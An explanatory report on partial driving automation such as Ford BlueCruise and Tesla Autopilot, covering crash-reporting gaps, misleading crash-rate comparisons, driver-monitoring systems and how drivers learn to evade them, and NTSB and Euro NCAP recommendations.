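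Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in all three cases but, as with the two Teslas that stopped on freeways, this may mean only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. UA.News states in one place that the system was active "for" 30 seconds before the truck crash, which would mean it was on the whole time. At 71 mph, a car travels about 950 metres in 30 seconds, so a crash could be reportable even if the driver had switched the system off and steered for more than half a kilometre.

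Tesla withheld the software versions and its descriptions of what happened as confidential business information, so the public cannot tell from the filings whether the cars were using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes similar redactions in the reports on the two freeway crashes. The public record could look much the same whether the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake, the driver fell asleep or the car steered off the road.

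### Why federal reports do not give a crash rate

To know how often people crash while using partial automation, researchers need to calculate

crash rate = crashes with the system on ÷ miles driven with the system on

Federal reports give an incomplete count of crashes involving partial automation and don't include the miles driven with it engaged. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report this mileage.

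Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash involving partial automation if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, sets off an airbag or requires a vehicle to be towed. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver described it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

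By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. These counts are not a reliable comparison of safety, partly because the companies learned of crashes in different ways. In 83% of Tesla's reports, the company had learned of the crash from data the car sent automatically. Ford's cars also sent data, but its data programmes did not alert the company when an airbag had gone off. Tesla drivers may also cover many more miles with partial automation on.

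Comparing the share of reported crashes that were fatal gives a rough idea of how many crashes Ford may have missed. Three of Ford's 35 reports involved deaths, or about 9%. Electrek's larger database, as UA.News describes it, contains 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, of which 69 were fatal, or about 1.5%. If Ford's crashes were equally likely to be fatal, three fatal crashes would suggest about 200 reportable crashes. This is only an illustration, since three is a very small number and crashes with a hands-free motorway system may be more severe. But the estimate is consistent with the NTSB's view that manufacturers other than Tesla probably underreport crashes.

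Recent increases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. UA.News reports that Electrek counted 264 for September, about 12% more. If Tesla owners drove more than 12% further with the systems on, crashes per mile fell. Some reports also arrive late. The Interstate 75 crash happened in May but appeared among the September filings.

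Police reports cannot easily show whether partial automation was on during a crash, because US law does not require cars to record it. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out.

### Why manufacturers' mileage figures can mislead

Manufacturers know how far their cars travel with partial automation on. Tesla has published figures for miles per crash that look much better than the American average, but it is difficult to find a fair comparison.

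Drivers tend to use partial automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than town roads. In the invented example below, partial automation increases the crash rate by 20% on both types of road.

| | Manual driving | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million motorway miles | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Crashes per million town miles | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 30% | 95% |
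| Crashes per million miles overall | 1.55 | 0.69 |

Partial automation is more dangerous on every road. Its overall crash rate appears 55% lower only because of where people use it.

Comparing motorway miles with motorway miles would remove this error, but others would remain. Drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain or roadworks, so the most difficult miles are counted as manual driving. A new car with automatic emergency braking should also crash less than the average American car, which is several years older. A company may also count only crashes that set off an airbag, then compare them with a national figure that includes less serious collisions.

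Manufacturers also have to decide how to count crashes in which the driver takes over just before impact. Leaving them out would make the automation look safer than it is, but counting every crash within 30 seconds of the takeover would include some that happened after the driver had been in control for a while. The Katy crash shows why neither rule can replace an investigation of what the driver and the system each did.

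### What insurance research has found

Insurance researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing cars that have partial automation with similar cars that do not. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this in 2024 for model year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs. The comparison cars had crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB, partial automation was not associated with a lower crash rate after adjusting for differences such as headlight quality. The institute concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience feature.

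This is better evidence on the effect of having partial automation than a comparison between Teslas and the average car, because both groups here already had other safety systems. But it does not measure the effect of using the automation. Suppose drivers use partial automation on journeys that produce only 10% of their crashes. If it raised or lowered the number of those crashes by 30%, their total would change by just 3%, which a study could easily miss. The cars were also fairly old, so the result may not apply to hands-free systems or to Full Self-Driving.

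The evidence therefore does not show that partial automation either reduces or increases crashes overall. By contrast, PARTS found a large reduction in crashes among cars with collision warning and emergency braking. Most new cars already have those systems, so partial automation should get credit only for any further crashes it prevents.

The strongest reason to expect some benefit is that continuous steering and distance control may correct small lapses before they become emergencies. But the same help makes longer lapses easier, as in San Antonio. Which effect is larger probably depends on the road and on how well the car keeps the driver watching the road.

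A manufacturer could test this by giving randomly chosen owners a free extension when their subscription to hands-free driving expires. Both Fords came with a three-year BlueCruise subscription, so owners who don't renew lose the hands-free mode but can still use the version that requires their hands on the wheel. Researchers could compare all crashes in the two groups, including those in manual driving, without deciding which system was on in the final seconds. They would need a very large number of cars because fatal crashes are rare, and the result would measure the effect of hands-free access rather than of partial automation as a whole.

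## Driver monitoring, training and limits on use

Drivers have less reason to watch the road when the car steers itself, so manufacturers fit systems that check whether they are still supervising. These systems track the driver's hands and eyes, which are only a rough guide to attention. Training aims to correct drivers' mistaken beliefs about the car. Built-in limits restrict where, how fast and for how long the car can drive when the driver is supervising it poorly.

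### What steering sensors and cameras can detect

A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. If it registers no force for a set time, the system treats the wheel as unheld. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first alert comes after 15 seconds. A driver who rests a hand lightly on the wheel may get this alert while watching the road closely. A driver reading a phone can prevent the alert by nudging the wheel with a knee.

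The steering wheel sensor may register very little force during a whole trip. In its investigation of a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Cameras come closer to measuring supervision because they track the driver's eyes and head. Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column, and its software assigns the driver's gaze to zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and the central screen. Only gaze at the windscreen counts as looking at the road. But the system estimates the direction of gaze without identifying what the driver is looking at, and the camera's view does not include an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

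NTSB investigators tested whether the system in a parked Mach-E could detect a driver looking at a phone. A man held a six-inch phone roughly where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers. When he looked at it, the system classed him as looking through the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. It almost always recognised when he looked just below the windscreen, so it was tracking his eyes fairly well. He was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver and may not have matched her position exactly, but the test shows that a driver can read a phone without getting an alert.

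Even a camera that could recognise the phone would not show whether a driver understood what was on the road. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, and they would have passed the camera's attention check. Ford's camera system also does not detect drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature infers drowsiness from uneven steering, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it cannot help while BlueCruise is on.

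The Department for Transport describes a simulator study in which researchers tried to measure attention more directly, using scalp electrodes to record drivers' brain responses to events. This method may track attention better than speed or lane position does, but according to the department's review, it would be impractical and intrusive in everyday driving.

### A glance pattern that avoids every alert

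Ford's system gives its first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instruments, a message appears there first and a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. The alerts then become more insistent, and the car finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

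A look at the road lasting just 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer. The invented sequence below uses this to avoid every alert.

| Time | Driver looks at | Ford's timer | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.8 seconds | Central screen | Reaches 4.8 seconds | None |
| 4.8 to 5 seconds | Road | Resets to zero | None |
| 5 to 9.8 seconds | Central screen | Reaches 4.8 seconds | None |
| 9.8 to 10 seconds | Road | Resets to zero | None |
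| 10 to 30 seconds | Same pattern four more times | Never reaches 5 seconds | None |

The driver looks away from the road for 28.8 out of 30 seconds, or 96% of the time. At 70 mph, the car travels about 150 metres during each long glance at the screen and six metres during each look at the road.

Few drivers would glance at the road so regularly, but less regular glances can have the same effect. The San Antonio driver's brief looks at the road kept resetting the timer in the last five seconds before the crash, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, during which he received two alerts.

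A system can catch this pattern by adding up short glances. According to the NTSB, to earn Euro NCAP's top safety rating, a car must alert the driver when they look away for more than three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to trigger a reset. The sequence in the table would set off an alert after about three seconds. If the driver shortened each long glance to 2.8 seconds, the running total would set off an alert after about 10.6 seconds.

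A determined driver might still avoid the alerts. Suppose the driver looks away three times for 2.9 seconds each, glances at the road for 0.2 seconds in between, and then watches the road for two seconds. If those two seconds clear the running total, the driver can repeat the pattern indefinitely and look away 78% of the time. If the system instead totals the time spent looking away over the last 30 seconds, without clearing it, no driver can look away for more than about a third of the time without an alert.

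### Drivers learn the timing of reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 drivers who had never used partial automation responded to attention reminders over a month. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, in which Autopilot relied on a torque sensor at the time. Autopilot's reminders began with a silent message and a flashing blue light, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

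The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. They stopped most of the reminders by nudging the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

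Drivers therefore received more reminders as the month went on, but let fewer escalate. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder stopped. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders and used the gaps between them for other activities.

In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display also rose by nine points, while the share spent looking at the display fell by eight. The time drivers spent looking at the road therefore seems to have barely changed. They mostly replaced looking at the display with looking at other things, such as their phones.

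The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how distracted these drivers would have been without reminders. It also examined behaviour only during the reminders and up to ten seconds before and after them, which may not represent the whole trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects a change in that driver's behaviour.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a related but less encouraging study, in which 29 people each drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Members of one group, who drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, were still distracted more than 30% of the time. Malay Mail (2024) reports 30% for all 29 drivers. The researchers could not tell whether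 the update had any effect, partly because they had begun recruiting people who drove more on motorways.

### Less looking away and fewer crashes

Shorter lapses should be safer if their number stays the same, but Mueller's drivers had more of them. Whether this trade reduces crashes depends on how quickly hazards develop. Suppose a driver has n lapses that each last L seconds, and can keep looking away for m seconds after a hazard appears and still respond in time. If L is longer than m, the total time during which a new hazard would catch the driver out is

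dangerous time = n × (L − m)

The invented figures below compare a few long lapses with many short ones.

| | 10 lapses of 12 seconds | 30 lapses of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Total time looking away | 120 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Dangerous time if the driver has 3 seconds to spare | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Dangerous time if the driver has 1 second to spare | 110 seconds | 120 seconds |

The short lapses are safer with three seconds to spare, even though the driver looks away for longer in total, but slightly worse with only one second. The formula also assumes that the driver sees the road properly between lapses. IIHS points out that lapses can be so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little value, as they probably were in San Antonio.

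The evidence shows that reminders can change what drivers do with their hands and how quickly they respond, but not that reminders prevent crashes. Neither the Tesla study nor the Volvo study measured crashes, and their samples were far too small to do so, since drivers usually cover even 12,000 miles without a serious collision.

### Training about limits or about the driver's role

Driver training can explain particular situations the system cannot handle, or it can focus on the driver's duty to supervise in all situations. In DeGuzman's 2019 experiment, trained drivers took over sooner when a failure was predictable, which supports teaching the system's limits.

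In a 2021 paper that the Department for Transport reviews, DeGuzman and Donmez argued that drivers cannot realistically learn and remember every limitation of a system. They recommended teaching drivers that the system can make mistakes and that they have to supervise it. If a course covers the situations behind 60% of failures and a driver remembers half of that material a year later, the course has prepared the driver for about 30% of failures. The driver may also assume that any situation the course left out is safe.

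Teaching drivers their role avoids this problem, but only if they act on what they learn. Clear instructions did not prevent the crashes in Victor's study or the late reactions in Lee's. The drivers in Mueller's study had 30 minutes of instruction in a parked car and an hour on the road, but Autopilot still locked out four of the 14.

Some limits, such as Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles, seem worth teaching individually because they are serious and hard to guess. But the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in the partial automation crashes it had investigated earlier, so better training might not have prevented them.

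The Department for Transport's review also covers training that helps drivers recognise gaps in their knowledge, which could help those who overestimate how well they understand the system. One study divided drivers into five groups by trust, behaviour and use of the system, and recommended special training for very trusting and very sceptical drivers. Another found that detailed training could increase trust after a failure. That may help a driver who has become too wary, but it could worsen over-trust in a driver who already relies on the system too much.

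Clearer displays could give drivers the same information when they need it. Studies in the review suggest large, high-contrast notices when the automation changes mode, and a windscreen projection that highlights the objects the car is responding to. A driver waiting to see whether cruise control has detected a stopped car would then know sooner. In one study of 22 people, displays combining detailed sound and visual information produced the most trust and the lowest perceived risk, which improves safety only if the system is reliable enough to justify that trust.

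### Names and marketing

Mueller and colleagues list product names and advertisements among the reasons some drivers expect their car to drive itself. This is plausible, since "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" imply more independence than "lane centring" does. The Department for Transport adds that people describe some systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which can confuse drivers about who is responsible. It suggests that the British government work with manufacturers to make advertising more accurate.

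In an IIHS survey described by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their partially automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

Names could explain part of that difference, but the systems also differ in how well they steer, whether they allow hands-free driving and who buys them. Showing randomly chosen people the same system under different names would isolate the name's effect on their expectations. It would not establish whether that effect lasts through months of driving, when experience may matter more than the name.

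### Limits built into the car

A built-in limit can work even when the driver misunderstands the system or ignores the instructions. The 2022 Mach-E had several such limits, but each was incomplete.

| Limit | How it worked in the Mach-E | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | On by default each time the car started | The driver could switch it off and still use BlueCruise |
| Speed cap | 80 mph in hands-free mode | Above 80 mph, the car switched to hands-required mode, which worked up to 113 mph |
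| Restricted roads | Hands-free mode only on approved motorways | Hands-required mode worked on most roads with suitable markings |
| Response to ignored alerts | The car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped | It could be left almost stationary in a live lane |

Restricting hands-free driving to approved roads keeps it away from junctions and pedestrians without relying on the driver to obey the manual. The restriction did not prevent the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which both happened on approved roads. The NTSB suggests that cars should also adapt to difficult conditions, for example by allowing less speeding in roadworks. This would make more sense than a single cap, because a speed that is reasonable on an empty motorway, such as 70 mph, can be reckless beside a closed lane.

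Slowing the car after the driver ignores alerts is useful if the driver is asleep or ill. But a car moving at 6 mph on a 70 mph road is a hazard, because traffic behind would approach it at 64 mph. A lockout instead prevents a driver who misuses the system from using it again on that trip. It can also deter misuse on later trips, though Mueller's study provides only weak evidence of this because so few drivers were locked out.

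A safeguard also has to be difficult to switch off, because the drivers who most need it may be the most likely to decline it. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that a recall added driver alerts to Teslas through a software update, but the regulator later found that some of the changes were optional and reversible.

Another approach is to make the driver do more of the steering. The NTSB cites research finding that systems that let the driver steer alongside the automation kept the car less precisely in its lane but kept the driver more engaged. In other research, newer systems that could steer for longer without interruption led to more distraction than older ones from the same manufacturer. Shared steering seems a promising way to maintain attention without an alarm, but having to keep hands on the wheel would remove the main attraction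 of hands-free driving.

### What investigators, regulators and testers ask for

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford and the American government on 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days. It wants regulators to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeats alerts often enough to keep glances away short. It asked Ford to provide the same monitoring in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, and reduce the speed tolerance. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do.

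These recommendations are not legally binding, and the NTSB did not specify a time limit for glances. In 2020, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop monitoring standards together. SAE did not respond. NHTSA continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025, but had not set a standard when the NTSB published its report in March 2026.

| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP's top rating | NTSB's recommendation |
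|---|---|---|---|
| Long glance away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds | Alerts timed to minimise looking away |
| Repeated short glances | Not counted | Alert after 10 seconds in 30 | Alert required, with no figure |
| Phone near the top of the wheel | Not detected in the NTSB's test | Detection required in certain positions | Must distinguish it from the road |

Euro NCAP's specified phone positions are on either side of the upper steering wheel and below the view through the windscreen. A car might therefore pass the test but fail to detect a phone held directly in line with the road, as in Philadelphia.

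IIHS rates partial automation separately, under a protocol published in March 2024. The tests cover eye and head tracking, use a phone-shaped object to check whether the system detects distraction, and include attempts to defeat the hands-on check, such as hanging a weight on the wheel. Both IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but a good relative rating does not mean a system has solved these problems. Euro NCAP tests adaptive cruise control, including against a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 81 mph, but IIHS and Consumer Reports do not.

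European law goes further than American law. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and set July 2026 as the date for requiring them in all new vehicles. The warnings must work in manual driving as well as with partial automation, which matters because people also look at their phones when driving manually.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while the driver remains responsible. The Department for Transport notes that some of these systems can begin a manoeuvre without the driver's confirmation. It warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on research into earlier partial automation, because drivers may find it harder to supervise a lane change they did not choose.

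### Objections and irritation

Ford's main objection to more automatic intervention is the false braking it could cause. Ford told the NTSB that it believes other manufacturers weigh this risk the same way. False braking is also a reason to let drivers switch off emergency braking, though a weaker one while BlueCruise is running, because the driver may not be ready to brake.

Better monitoring raises privacy concerns. The Department for Transport says that drivers may accept the collection of physiological data for safety but object if the data could raise their insurance premiums.

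Stricter monitoring will produce more alerts, some of them false. About half of the reminders in Mueller's study, or roughly one every six miles, came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver was touching the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may have believed they were complying. As with false collision warnings, drivers who keep getting unwarranted reminders may learn to silence them without looking up.

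A camera could prevent many of these unnecessary reminders by recognising that a driver with still hands is watching the road. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that systems could respond sooner to drivers who have recently ignored several alerts. This would spare most attentive drivers, but it would repeatedly penalise anyone whose eyes or hands the sensors often misread.

Drivers may accept firm measures such as lockouts more readily if they know the purpose. Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* reports that a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced lockouts found them irritating. Yet after hearing the purpose, most people in the survey agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. The message in the car may not explain the purpose well enough, since three of the four drivers whom Autopilot locked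 out in Mueller's study tried to switch it on again during the same trip.
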